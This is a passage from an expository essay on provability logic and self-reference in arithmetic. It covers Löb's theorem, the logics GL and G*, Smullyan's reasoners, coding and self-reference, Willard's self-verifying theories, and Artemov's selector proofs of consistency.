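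Löb's theorem also applies to individual sentences. PA proves □P → P (if PA proves P, then P) only when it proves P, although we may accept □P → P for every P because we are confident that everything PA proves is true.

Whether PA proves its own consistency also depends on which formula expresses provability. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) reports that Mostowski found a formula for provability in PA whose consistency statement PA proves. A simple example is "x has a proof and x is not the sentence 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, this formula holds of exactly the theorems of PA, like the usual one, yet PA proves that it does not hold of 0 = 1. The formula violates D2 because PA cannot rule out that it holds of "0 = 0" and "0 = 0 → 0 = 1" but not of "0 = 1" without proving its own consistency in the usual sense. Rosser's version of provability also has a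 consistency statement that PA proves, according to *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019). Conversely, Visser observes that the formula x = x satisfies all three conditions although it has nothing to do with proofs. Satisfying the conditions therefore shows that a theory can prove certain laws about a formula, but not that the formula means "provable".

### Obeying the laws without proving them

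Löb's theorem is true of Q, even though Q does not prove the laws used above, because of a result Pavel Pudlák published in 1985. Some formula defines an initial part of Q's numbers, called a cut, in which the axioms of S¹₂ hold. The cut contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, but it may leave out anomalous objects like Heck's Augustus Caesar. Q can therefore interpret S¹₂ by restricting quantifiers to numbers in the cut.

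If Q proved that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in Q, it would also prove that no number in the cut does. Q would then interpret S¹₂ together with Con(Q). Visser's version of the second incompleteness theorem rules this out, since it implies that no consistent theory with a computable list of axioms interprets S¹₂ plus its own consistency sentence.

Löb's theorem for Q follows in the same way. Suppose Q proves □P → P. Then Q plus ¬P proves ¬□P, which amounts, within the cut, to the consistency of Q plus ¬P. So Q plus ¬P is inconsistent, and therefore Q proves P.

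Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson had already shown in 1976, by a very different method, that Q does not prove its own consistency. They considered PA⁻, which has the ordinary algebraic laws of addition, multiplication and order but no induction, and asked whether it could prove the consistency of even a trivial system. Visser reduces their example to a language of two sentences, ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥. The only axiom is ⊥ → ⊥, and the only rule is to infer ⊥ from ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥. This system never proves ⊥, because the first ⊥ in a proof would have to be inferred from an earlier ⊥.

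PA⁻ cannot prove this, at least under one standard coding of sequences. Bezboruah and Shepherdson built a model of PA⁻ containing a sequence of non-standard length that starts with endless copies of ⊥ → ⊥ and ends with endless copies of ⊥. Every ⊥ has another before it, so each follows by the rule from an earlier ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥, and the sequence counts as a proof of ⊥. No model of EA contains such a sequence.

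Q is too weak to prove even that a system with two sentences is consistent, so its failure to prove its own consistency is poor evidence that it reasons about itself. EA can prove the two-sentence system consistent, but showing that it cannot prove Con(EA) requires Gödel's argument.

### The logic of provability

The modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, contains the general laws of provability without the rest of arithmetic. Its formulas are built from letters such as p and q, the usual connectives and the box. Its axioms are the tautologies of ordinary logic, D2, and Löb's theorem in the form □(□p → p) → □p. Its rules let one infer B from A and A → B, and □A from A.

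D3 is missing from the list because it follows from the rest, as Saul Kripke, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently discovered. Let q be "p and □p". If p is true and q is provable, then p is provable too, so q is true. This makes p → (□q → q) a theorem, and hence also □p → □(□q → q). Löb's axiom gives □(□q → q) → □q, so □p implies □q. Since q includes □p, □q implies □□p, and therefore □p → □□p.

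Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that these axioms are complete. A formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing its letters with sentences of arithmetic and reading the box as provability in PA. Bruno Marchal, in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (2004), notes that the same holds for standard set theory and other extensions of PA. These theories must not prove false Σ₁ sentences. Set theory proves far more about numbers than PA does, but both prove the same general laws of this kind about their own provability.

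Solovay also found the logic of what is true about provability in PA, whether or not PA proves it. This logic, G*, consists of the theorems of GL, all formulas □p → p, and everything that follows from these by modus ponens. It contains ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, which is not a theorem of GL. GL does contain ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, so PA proves that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

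G* cannot include the rule that infers □A from A. If it did, its theorem □⊥ → ⊥ would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would then give □⊥, and ⊥ would follow. Although PA is undecidable, both logics are decidable, so an algorithm can determine whether any given law of this sort is true of PA and whether PA can prove it.

### Smullyan's reasoners

In *Forever Undecided* (1987), Raymond Smullyan restated these results as puzzles about people. Bp now means that a reasoner believes p or will believe it at some point. Each type in the table has all the abilities of the types above it.

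| Type | What the reasoner gains | Matching condition on a theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | believes every tautology, and believes q on believing p and p → q | ordinary logic |
| 2 | believes that their beliefs are closed under that rule | D2 |
| 3 | on believing p, believes that they believe p | D1 |
| 4 | believes Bp → BBp for every p | D3 |
| G | believes B(Bp → p) → Bp for every p | Löb's theorem, proved within the theory |

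Type 4 is a natural stopping point because reasoners of type 4 know that they are of type 4. They believe each of the laws that define the type, and whenever they believe something, they believe that they believe it. A further type for reasoners who know that they are of type 4 would contain the same reasoners.

Smullyan's reasoners acquire self-referential beliefs by visiting an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native says, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If k is the proposition that the native is a knight, a visitor who accepts the island's rules now believes k ↔ ¬Bk. The visitor could avoid this belief by doubting the rules, but a theory that contains Q always proves an equivalence of this form, by the diagonal lemma.

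The more visitors know about their own reasoning, the less they have to trust it before their beliefs go wrong. A visitor of type 1 who believes that all their beliefs are true ends up believing k and also believing that they do not believe k. Smullyan calls this "peculiar", though it need not involve a contradiction. A visitor of type 3 becomes inconsistent merely by trusting that they will never be peculiar, and a visitor of type 4 merely by trusting that they are consistent.

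A story about a self-fulfilling belief illustrates Löb's theorem. A doctor tells a reasoner of type 4 that a cure will work if the reasoner believes in it. The reasoner trusts the doctor but has no reason to expect to form that belief. A native then says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." The reasoner works out that believing the native to be a knight would lead to believing in the cure, which would make the cure work. This is what the native claimed, so the reasoner concludes that the native is a knight and comes to believe in the cure without any medical evidence.

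Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if they believe Bp → p only when they also believe p. In these terms, Löb's theorem states that a reasoner of type 4 is modest if, for every q, there is some p for which they believe p ↔ (Bp → q). Such a reasoner also believes that they are modest, which makes them type G.

A reasoner is stable if they believe p whenever they believe that they believe p. Anyone whose beliefs are all true is stable. Suppose a consistent reasoner of type 4 with these self-referential beliefs believes that they are stable. They then believe BBp → Bp for every p, including a contradiction ⊥. The statement BB⊥ → B⊥ has the form Bq → q, with B⊥ as q, so by Löb's theorem they believe B⊥. Because they are consistent, they do not believe ⊥ itself, so they are unstable.

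If PA is consistent, then PA with the extra axiom ¬Con(PA) is a consistent theory that proves its own stability without being stable. It proves that PA is inconsistent, so it also proves that it is itself inconsistent, and hence that every sentence is provable in it. It therefore proves □□A → □A for every A, which amounts to proving that it is stable. It is not stable, because it proves □⊥ but not ⊥. If all of PA's theorems are true, PA is stable but does not prove that it is.

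### Marchal's Löbian machines

Marchal claims most explicitly that some systems differ in kind because of what they know about themselves. He calls a machine universal if it can carry out any computation. A machine that proves theorems of arithmetic is universal if it can prove every true Σ₁ sentence. For such a machine, p → □p (if p is true, the machine can prove p) is true for every Σ₁ sentence p. Marchal calls the machine "Löbian" if it can also prove each of these implications. He describes a Löbian machine as knowing that it is universal, where knowing means only believing correctly. This claim is part of his larger argument that the laws of physics derive from what machines can believe about themselves, but it can be judged separately.

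D3 is a special case of p → □p, because □A is a Σ₁ sentence. But Marchal's test does not guarantee D2. The formula "x has a proof and x is not the sentence 0 = 1" passes the test in PA, yet PA proves the consistency statement built from this formula. Marchal avoids this problem by listing D2 as a separate property of his machines. The test is also stronger than Löb's theorem requires, since the theorem's proof uses p → □p only when p has the form □A.

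Q proves every true Σ₁ sentence but lacks the induction needed to prove the general laws, while EA and PA prove them. This supports Marchal, but Smullyan defines a Löbian system as one that proves P whenever it proves □P → P, and Q meets that definition. The two definitions agree for theories that satisfy D1, D2 and D3. They classify Q differently because it obeys Löb's theorem but cannot prove it.

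In intermediate cases, a weak theory proves some general laws about provability but not all of them. With a well-chosen coding and system of proof, PA⁻ proves the laws of a modal logic that Visser calls WfL, which is slightly weaker than GL. Both logics prove that any two sentences equivalent to their own unprovability are equivalent to each other, but only GL proves that such a sentence is equivalent to the consistency sentence.

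If we compare theories by interpretation, the boundary between Q and S¹₂ disappears, because Q can interpret S¹₂ on a cut. A boundary remains between R and Q. Like Q, R proves every true Σ₁ sentence, so it is universal in Marchal's sense. But R cannot interpret S¹₂, because S¹₂ proves the axioms of Q and R cannot interpret Q. Visser adds that R can interpret R plus Con(R), if the consistency sentence is written in a suitable form. Q cannot interpret Q plus Con(Q).

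Marchal has therefore identified an exact difference between theories that obey certain laws and theories that prove them. It is a difference in kind in that a precise property separates the two groups, and PA and set theory sharing the logic GL suggests that the property matters. But adding facts about an outside subject can move a theory from the first group to the second, so it is not a difference in kind in a sense that would rule this out. Adding induction to Q, for example, gives PA, and the induction axioms are as much about numbers as the axioms for multiplication are.

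"Knowing that it is universal" also overstates what PA can prove. For each Σ₁ sentence p, PA proves p → □p, meaning that if p is true, then p is provable in PA. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves the converse, □p → p, only if it already proves p.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

The standard logics of knowledge and belief assume that agents know more about their own knowledge and beliefs than PA can prove about its own provability. Let Kp mean that an agent knows p. In S5, the usual logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true (Kp → p), and agents know when they do not know something. It follows that they also know when they do know something. KD45, the usual logic of belief, assumes that agents never believe a contradiction and always have correct beliefs about what they do and do not believe.

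Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, asks what happens if agents whose knowledge follows the logic S5, or whose beliefs follow KD45, can form sentences such as "If I know this sentence, then p". The proof of Löb's theorem then works for knowledge as it does for provability. Since S5 has Kp → p as an axiom for every p, every sentence becomes a theorem. KD45 has ¬B⊥ as a theorem, so the argument for the second incompleteness theorem yields B⊥, a contradiction. Researchers who design proof-based agents call the same difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

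Ahrenbach keeps the principles that knowledge is true and that beliefs are consistent, and gives up introspection instead. In his two "Löb-safe" logics, agents can know or believe something without knowing or believing that they do, and can lack knowledge or a belief without being aware of lacking it. He keeps the rule that agents know every theorem of the logic, but adds a limit on belief. In the stronger logic, agents believe p only if they do not believe that they fail to know p, and in the weaker one, only if they do not know that they fail to know p.

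This blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, but self-reference can still produce a contradiction about knowledge. Take a sentence k equivalent to ¬Kk, "I do not know this sentence". If the agent knows k, then k is true, so the agent does not know k. The agent therefore does not know k. Since this is equivalent to k, the logic proves k. But agents know every theorem, so the agent knows k, which is a contradiction. This argument does not use introspection. It combines two of Smullyan's results in *Forever Undecided*. The first is that a type 1 reasoner who believes p ↔ ¬Bp and Bp → p becomes peculiar. The second is that a peculiar reasoner is inconsistent if, whenever they believe something, they also believe that they believe it. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem cannot be derived in his logics, but not that the logics remain consistent once they contain such sentences. This argument does not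 apply to his belief operator, because beliefs need not be true.

An agent that can form the sentence k must therefore give up either the principle that knowledge is true or the rule that it knows every theorem. GL drops the principle, □p → p, and G* drops the rule. A logic can also avoid the contradiction by preventing k from being formed. Ahrenbach rejects this because a logic without self-reference would be too limited for anything like a human reasoner, but the loss can be smaller than he suggests. Marchal follows a definition in Plato's *Theaetetus* and counts p as known when p is both provable and true. For each sentence p, PA can express this as "p and □p". Knowledge of this kind is always true, covers every theorem and allows agents to know that they know. To produce k, the diagonal lemma would need a single formula that PA proves equivalent to "p and □p" for every sentence p. PA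 has no such formula, so the contradiction doesn't arise. If all of PA's theorems are true, the usual provability formula holds of exactly the known sentences, but PA cannot prove that it does. An agent with this kind of knowledge can still form self-referential sentences about what it can prove, though not about what it knows.

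## Whether a coded sentence is really about the system

When PA proves that the sentence with code 2430 is provable, it proves only that some number stands in a certain arithmetical relation to 2430. Nothing in PA's language connects 2430 with the formula 0 = 0. That connection comes from a table of codes that someone chose, and with a different table the same theorem could be read as being about another formula, or about no formula at all. On this view, PA and Presburger arithmetic are both theories of numbers, and PA describes itself only because we read it that way.

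### The case for an outside interpreter

Grabmayr (2018), in *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings*, distinguishes two layers of meaning in an arithmetical formula. The formula "there is a y such that 2 × y = x" ordinarily means that x is even, and a coding adds a second meaning. If we give PA's theorems even codes and all other strings odd codes, as we could for Presburger arithmetic, the formula picks out the theorems. PA then "proves its own consistency" by proving that the code of 0 = 1 is odd, although PA itself has not changed.

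Gödel's own account gives the objection some support. In a footnote to his 1931 paper, quoted in *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference* (Kripke, 2020), he says that the undecidable sentence initially asserts only that the result of a certain substitution is unprovable. That result then turns out, "so to speak by chance", to be the sentence itself.

Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, borrows a story from the philosopher John Perry about an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he won't know who or where he is until he is ready to say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and "this place is aisle five". Until then, he can talk about the man in aisle five without thinking of that man as himself. Similarly, PA proves facts about the system with certain axioms, which is PA itself, but it has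 no word for "I" or "this theory".

### Reference by name and by description

*Self-Reference Upfront* (Grabmayr and Visser, 2020) distinguishes two ways a sentence of arithmetic can refer to itself. The sentence can contain a term for its own code, or it can quantify over a class that includes its code. Most general statements about numbers, such as "Every number equals itself", refer to themselves in the second way, so logicians usually concentrate on the first. Standard arithmetic has no word like "this", which would provide a third way.

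Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, use a criterion that goes back to Kreisel and Henkin. A sentence ascribes to itself the property that A(x) expresses if it has the form A(t), where t is a term whose value is the code of A(t).

The sentence D from the usual diagonal lemma does not meet this criterion, because it contains no name for itself. It has the form "there is a y such that S(b, y) and A(y)", which describes a sentence as the result of a substitution, and D fits that description. The sentence A(⌜D⌝) contains a numeral for D's code, but it is a different sentence and refers to D, not to itself. The lemma shows only that the theory proves D and A(⌜D⌝) equivalent.

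Heck's *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* shows that this difference can matter. One example is the sentence "The right-hand side of this sentence is true if and only if its left-hand side is false." Its left half states that the right half is true, and its right half states that the left half is false, which is a contradiction however we assign truth values. If we add a truth predicate to PA and construct the corresponding sentence by the standard proof of the diagonal lemma, the result begins with "there is", so it has no left or right half. Both claims about its halves are therefore false, which makes them equivalent, and PA proves the formal version of a sentence that is paradoxical in English.

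One of Heck's remedies is to add symbols for many more computable functions. For every formula A(x) there is then a term t such that the theory proves t = ⌜A(t)⌝, so A(t) contains a name for itself. The enlarged theory is no stronger than PA, which can already define these functions. Heck also proves a version of the lemma for PA's ordinary language that preserves the arrangement of "and", "or" and "if and only if", which is enough to recover the paradox. But in *Diagonalization and Self-Reference*, Heck concludes that the usual construction does not give sentences that are self-referential in the strictest sense. Theories of equal strength can therefore differ in whether they allow strict self-reference, because it depends partly on their vocabulary.

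The gap between equivalence and identity also affects the familiar argument that Gödel's sentence is true because it states that it is unprovable and it is unprovable. *On Arithmetical Truth of the Self-Referential Sentences* (2016) argues that this form of argument is invalid. If "states" requires only a provable equivalence, there is a simple counterexample. Assume that PA is consistent and add the false axiom ¬Con(PA). The new theory proves both this axiom and the claim that the axiom's code equals itself, so it proves the two equivalent. In this sense the axiom "states" that its code equals itself. Its code does equal itself, but the axiom is false. The argument does work for the Gödel sentence of PA if all of PA's theorems are true, because the equivalence is then true as well. It also works for what *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) calls direct self-reference,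 in which the sentence is the claim that its own code has the property.

### Sentences that name themselves

Kripke sees nothing wrong with direct self-reference. We can give the name "Jack" to the string of marks "Jack is short" before we interpret it. Once interpreted, it is a meaningful sentence about itself. For arithmetic, he adds a new constant a for each formula A(x), with an axiom that equates a with the code of A(a). These axioms prove nothing new about numbers, because replacing each constant with its numeral turns any proof in the new system into a proof in the old one. If A(x) means "x is unprovable in the new system", Gödel's first theorem follows.

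Kripke makes this claim about sentences, not the propositions they express. In *A Note on the Possibility of Self-Reference in Mathematics*, Lev (2019) argues that a proposition about its own provability would violate an axiom of set theory that prevents sets from containing themselves, even indirectly. He represents a proposition as a set built from whatever the proposition is about. The argument does not affect Kripke's construction, because a string that contains a name for itself does not contain itself.

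Kripke's other method changes the coding but not the language. He starts with a prime coding that uses only primes from 3 upwards, so every code is odd and the even numbers are unused. For each formula A(x), he takes one sentence of the form "there is an x such that x = n and A(x)". If its code is k, he gives the code 2k to the sentence "there is an x such that x = 2k and A(x)". Suppose A(x) means "x is even" and k is 15, though real codes are far larger. The sentence "there is an x such that x = 30 and x is even" then has the code 30, and PA proves it. Under the original coding, PA refutes any sentence equivalent to "my code is even", because all codes are odd.

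Many logicians consider such codings contrived and require the code of an expression to be larger than the codes of its parts. Kripke's coding breaks this rule. The ordinary numeral for 30 is a 0 with thirty strokes, so it contains the numeral for every number from 0 to 30. These 31 numerals need different codes, so at least one code is 30 or more. Under the rule, a formula containing them all must therefore have a code above 30.

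Grabmayr and Visser get round this with shorter numerals, which build up numbers by repeated doubling. They list all expressions in stages, with each expression after its parts, and fill spare places with ordinary numerals. At stage k they take the next formula, insert the short numeral for 2ᵏ⁺⁴, and put the result at place 2ᵏ⁺⁴ on the list. The formula produced at stage 10 therefore has the code 16,384 and contains a short numeral for 16,384. They conclude that either reasonable codings must meet stricter conditions than logicians usually impose, or the ordinary language of arithmetic already allows sentences to name themselves, but they do not say which.

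### Sentences that assert their own provability

In *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*, Halbach and Visser identify three choices behind any supposedly self-referential sentence: the coding, the formula that expresses the property, and the method of making the sentence refer to itself. Henkin's question about a sentence that asserts its own provability shows how much the last two can matter.

In a language with enough terms, some term t names the sentence "t ≠ t and t is provable". We can define a formula Prov*(x) as "x ≠ t and x is provable". It excludes only the sentence that t names, which a consistent theory does not prove because it includes t ≠ t. So Prov* holds of exactly the theorems. But Prov*(t) is the sentence that t names, so it ascribes provability to itself by the Kreisel–Henkin criterion, and the theory refutes it. If Prov* is built from a standard provability predicate, applying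 the usual diagonal method to it gives a different sentence that also ascribes provability to itself, and the theory proves that one.

Grabmayr and colleagues regard the refutable sentence as accidental, because its term comes from a trick that works for only one formula. They exclude it by requiring a uniform method for all formulas and restricting the coding. No such restriction is needed for a provability predicate that satisfies D1, D2 and D3, because by Löb's theorem every sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability is a theorem. Other properties lack this guarantee, and Halbach suggests that we should perhaps remain sceptical about representing full self-reference in arithmetic.

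### Provable statements of consistency

The choice of formula also determines whether PA proves "PA is consistent". PA proves it when the formula for provability is Rosser's, which counts a proof only if no proof of the negation has a smaller code. Let m be the code of a proof of 0 ≠ 1. A proof of 0 = 1 then counts only if its code is no larger than m. If PA is consistent, no number up to m codes a proof of 0 = 1, and PA can prove this case by case. PA therefore proves that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable.

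Solomon Feferman kept the usual definition of proof and changed the description of the axioms. He recalls in *My route to arithmetization* that he took the longest consistent initial part of PA's list of axioms. An axiom fits this description if it and all the axioms before it are jointly consistent. PA proves that each finite part of its list is consistent, so for each actual axiom, PA proves that it fits. PA also proves that the axioms fitting the description are consistent as a whole, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and the last of these in the list could not fit the description.

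If PA is consistent, Rosser's formula is true of exactly PA's theorems, and Feferman's description is true of exactly its axioms. Many logicians nevertheless deny, with good reason, that the resulting statements express PA's consistency. Both statements could be true even if PA were inconsistent. Rosser's would be true if the proof of 0 ≠ 1 still came before every proof of 0 = 1. Feferman's would be true because his description would pick out a shorter list of axioms that was still consistent.

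Feferman concluded that some results need more than a formula that is true of the right things. Franks (2005), in *The metamathematics of very weak arithmetics*, describes this as a demand for "intensional" arithmetization, which takes account of how a formula defines its subject. Gödel's first theorem is usually thought not to need it, because an undecidable sentence is undecidable whatever it means. The claim that PA cannot prove its own consistency does depend on what a sentence means. *Second Thoughts on Gödel's Second Theorem* disputes that the contrast is this sharp, partly because the claim that different provability formulas agree relies on an informal assumption of consistency. Rosser's formula, for instance, agrees with the usual one only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

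Feferman also showed that consistency remains unprovable if a finite part of PA, such as Q, proves that each axiom fits the description and proves this of nothing else. His own description fails this test. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen set the harder task of showing that PA proves no sentence that can reasonably be said to express its consistency. Grabmayr follows the usual approach of requiring a provability formula to satisfy D1, D2 and D3, which excludes both devices. Detlefsen rejects this requirement, and it does risk circularity because unprovability is derived from these conditions. The argument from a hypothetical inconsistency is more persuasive because it does not rely on them. Sergei Artemov raises a different challenge. He holds that an infinite list of formulas expresses consistency better than any single sentence.

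### What survives a change of code

No machine could use the coding that gave every theorem an even number, because no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of PA. This defect does not depend on anyone's intentions. Grabmayr argues that an acceptable coding must let a machine recognise codes and compute the code of an expression from the codes of its parts. This requirement also rules out less obvious codings. Under one that he describes, a machine can carry out every grammatical construction except negation, and for certain theories a simple formula again picks out the theorems. The diagonal lemma fails under this coding because a machine cannot compute substitution into complex formulas.

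A program can translate between any two acceptable codings by building up the same expression in both. Any theory that contains R has a formula for this translation, and Grabmayr uses it to show that Gödel's second theorem holds for every acceptable coding. If a formula satisfies D1, D2 and D3 under such a coding, a consistent theory containing R cannot prove the consistency statement built from that formula. Tarski's theorem on truth also holds for every acceptable coding.

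The objection is therefore weaker than it seems. The choice of coding determines which numbers stand for which formulas, but not whether a system has formulas for both substitution and provability. PA has both under every acceptable coding, and Presburger arithmetic does not have both under any coding. Gödel's sentence is a particular string of arithmetical symbols, and if PA is consistent, it does not prove that string, even if everyone reads it as a statement about numbers.

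What a theory proves about itself is less stable than its ability to represent its own syntax. Feferman used his alternative descriptions to show that PA interprets PA plus ¬Con(PA). PA plus ¬Con(PA) trivially interprets PA, so the two theories are equally strong under interpretation. Yet PA plus ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, which PA does not do if its theorems are true.

PA can represent proofs in set theory the same way it represents its own proofs, and nothing in its language marks one of the two systems as PA itself. The intrinsic difference between PA and Presburger arithmetic is that PA can represent formal systems in general, and PA happens to be one of them.

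## Theories built to certify their own consistency

PA can represent its own proofs and prove general laws about them, but if it is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency sentence, Con(PA). Several logicians have still tried to get a theory to certify its own consistency. Dan Willard weakened the arithmetic, Sergei Artemov changed what counts as a proof of consistency, and Bryan Ford changed the logic.

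### Willard's self-verifying theories

Stephen Kleene noticed in 1938 that the diagonal lemma makes it easy to write an axiom stating the consistency of the theory that contains it. The axiom amounts to "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence". But adding it often makes the theory inconsistent. PA with such an axiom still satisfies the three derivability conditions and proves its own consistency sentence, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it proves everything.

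In *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Willard (2020) calls a theory self-justifying only if it proves a statement of its own consistency and is in fact consistent. He had been building such theories since 1993. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not rule them out because they do not assume that every arithmetical operation always has a result.

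An operation is total in a theory if the theory proves that the operation has a result for every input. Multiplication is total in Q and PA, which have a symbol for it. Willard replaces the symbol with a relation, "x times y is z". His theories prove that 3 times 5 is 15, and that x times y equals y times x whenever the product exists. They do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

In the theories he discusses most, addition and doubling are total. The other function symbols stand for operations whose results are never larger than their inputs, such as subtraction, division and taking roots. Each theory starts from a base theory, which may be PA itself, rewritten in this language. Its axioms also refer to Π₁ ("pi-one") sentences, which state that every number passes some test that a machine can carry out. Con(PA) is an example. There are four groups of axioms:

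1. Axioms that define 0, 1, addition and doubling.
2. A finite list of axioms that is enough to settle any claim a bounded calculation can check.
3. For each Π₁ sentence A, the axiom "if some number codes a proof of A in the base theory, then A".
4. An axiom stating that no Π₁ sentence and its negation both have proofs from these four groups, including this axiom.

The third group of axioms gives the new theory every Π₁ theorem of the base theory. If the base theory is PA plus Con(PA), the new theory proves Con(PA), which PA does not. Willard's theories are therefore not simply weaker than PA. They can also express multiplication, which Presburger arithmetic cannot, but they can't prove that every number has a square. If they could, they could also prove that any x and y have a product, because (x + y)² − x² − y² = 2xy.

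### Why the method of proof matters

The axiom in the fourth group applies only to a kind of proof called a semantic tableau. Unlike an ordinary Hilbert-style proof, a tableau has no rule that lets us infer B once we have proved A and "if A then B". It starts with the negation of the sentence to be proved and breaks sentences into their parts, branching wherever there are alternatives, until every branch contains a sentence and its negation. To prove q from the axioms p and p → q, we start with ¬q and add p → q. This gives one branch with ¬p, which contradicts the axiom p, and another with q, which contradicts ¬q.

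The tableau method proves the same theorems as a Hilbert-style system, but its proofs can be far longer because it doesn't allow a lemma to be proved once and then reused. A longer proof has a larger code, and a theory without total multiplication may be unable to prove that such a large number exists. The theory can therefore rule out tableau proofs of a contradiction without being able to rule out Hilbert-style ones.

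Willard proved that his theories are consistent under tableau proofs as long as the axioms of the base theory are true of the natural numbers. Roughly, this is because addition produces large numbers too slowly for Gödel's argument, which requires a number big enough to encode its own description. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, which has 12 binary digits, only about one per step. Squaring 2 ten times in succession gives 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 1,025 binary digits, ample room to encode the ten steps that produced it. If the theory made multiplication total, Gödel's argument would work and the theory would be inconsistent.

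A change in the logic that adds no theorems can have the same effect. If a tableau may include "A or not A" as an axiom at any point, we can prove B by splitting into two branches, with the proof of "if A then B" under A and the proof of A under ¬A. The whole tableau is about as long as the two proofs combined, so lemmas are available again. "A or not A" was already a theorem, but proofs are now much shorter, and the self-consistency axiom covers these shorter proofs too. If the base theory proves the usual laws of addition and multiplication, the new theory becomes inconsistent. Willard found that he could safely allow lemmas that are Π₁ or Σ₁ sentences, but not "A or not A" for every sentence A of the form "for every x there is a y such that …".

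### How far the exceptions extend

A consistent theory that proves its own consistency for Hilbert-style proofs cannot even prove that addition is total. Pavel Pudlák proved most of this result in 1985, and Robert Solovay described a stronger version to Willard by telephone in 1994, using methods due to Edward Nelson and to Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris. In Solovay's version, no consistent theory proves its own consistency for Hilbert-style proofs if it also proves that every number has a successor, that successors behave as they do in Q, and that addition and multiplication obey their usual laws whenever they have results.

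The proof uses cuts, like those that allow Q to interpret stronger theories. It starts with the set of numbers x for which y + x exists for every y. Zero is in this set. If x is in the set, so is x + 1, because y + (x + 1) is the successor of y + x. If x and z are in the set, so is x + z, because y + (x + z) equals (y + x) + z. Addition is therefore total within the set, and repeating the construction gives a smaller set in which multiplication is also total. If the theory proved that no number codes a proof of a contradiction, it would prove the same for numbers in the smaller set, where there is enough arithmetic for Gödel's argument.

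| Operations that are total | Proofs for which some such theories declare their own consistency |
|---|---|
| not even successor | Hilbert-style proofs |
| successor and addition | tableaux, but not Hilbert-style proofs |
| successor, addition and multiplication | usually neither |

The last row has at least one exception. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) describes specially written axioms for a theory with total multiplication and induction for bounded formulas. The theory can assert its own consistency for Herbrand-style proofs and remain consistent. These proofs can differ exponentially in length from tableau proofs.

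Willard's theories with total addition contain enough arithmetic to interpret Q on a cut, so they are essentially undecidable, like PA. A theory can therefore represent its own syntax, be essentially incomplete and still prove a version of its own consistency. But the proof is one line that cites an axiom, so it gives no reason to believe that the theory is consistent. That reason comes from Willard's theorem, provable in PA, that if the base theory is consistent, so is the self-justifying theory built from it. When the base theory is PA, we still have to trust that PA is consistent.

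### What PA proves about its own parts

PA has infinitely many axioms, but any one proof uses only finitely many. Andrzej Mostowski showed in 1952 that PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts. If PAₙ is the theory with just the first n axioms of PA, then for each n, PA proves Con(PAₙ).

The obvious argument for PA's consistency is that its axioms are true, its rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is false. PA cannot express this argument for all formulas at once because, by Tarski's theorem, it has no formula that defines arithmetical truth. It can express the argument for formulas of limited complexity, measured by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate. For each n there is a formula Trₙ, called a partial truth definition, such that PA proves "Trₙ(⌜A⌝) if and only if A" for every sentence A of complexity up to n.

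Given a finite part of PA, we choose n large enough that the truth predicate Trₙ applies to all its axioms. A proof from these axioms may use formulas too complex for Trₙ, but PA can show that any proof of 0 = 1 could be rewritten without them. PA then proves by induction that every line of the rewritten proof is true in the sense of Trₙ. Since 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, no such proof exists.

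A larger part of PA may need a larger n, and no single Trₙ covers all of PA's axioms, so the separate consistency proofs do not combine into a proof of "for every n, PAₙ is consistent". PA could derive Con(PA) from that sentence, because it can prove that every proof uses finitely many axioms.

Proof-checking software has a similar limit. Isabelle/HOL checks proofs in higher-order logic, and *HOL in HOL* (2026) builds a copy of this logic inside the program. Without an axiom of infinity, the copy cannot interpret arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem does not apply. Isabelle/HOL proves the copy consistent by constructing finite models. Stronger results require an extra type large enough to serve as a universe of sets.

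### Artemov's selector proof

In a 2019 preprint, Artemov argued that PA can prove its own consistency even though it cannot prove Con(PA). *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) treats consistency as an infinite list of formulas, called the consistency schema: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on.

If PA is consistent, even Q proves every formula on the list by calculation, so proving them one at a time achieves little. Artemov asks for a selector proof. This consists of a computable procedure, the selector, that produces a PA proof of any given formula on the list, and a single proof in PA that the selector always works.

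Artemov points out that mathematicians already reason this way. For example, complete induction lets us assume that a property holds of all numbers smaller than x when proving that it holds of x. PA has no single sentence that states this principle for every formula, but textbooks show how to derive it for any formula we choose, and we regard that as a proof of the principle. He finds the same pattern in David Hilbert's programme for proving mathematics consistent. Hilbert wanted an operation that would show any given derivation to be free of contradiction, and a proof that the operation always succeeds.

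Artemov's selector takes a derivation D in PA and constructs a proof that D does not contain 0 = 1:

1. Join all the formulas in D with "and" to form a single sentence C, reading any free variables as "for every number".
2. Choose n large enough for Trₙ to apply to C, and prove "if C, then Trₙ(⌜C⌝)".
3. Prove C. This is easy, because D already contains a proof of each formula in C.
4. Conclude that every formula in D is true in the sense of Trₙ.
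5. Prove that 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, and conclude that it does not occur in D.

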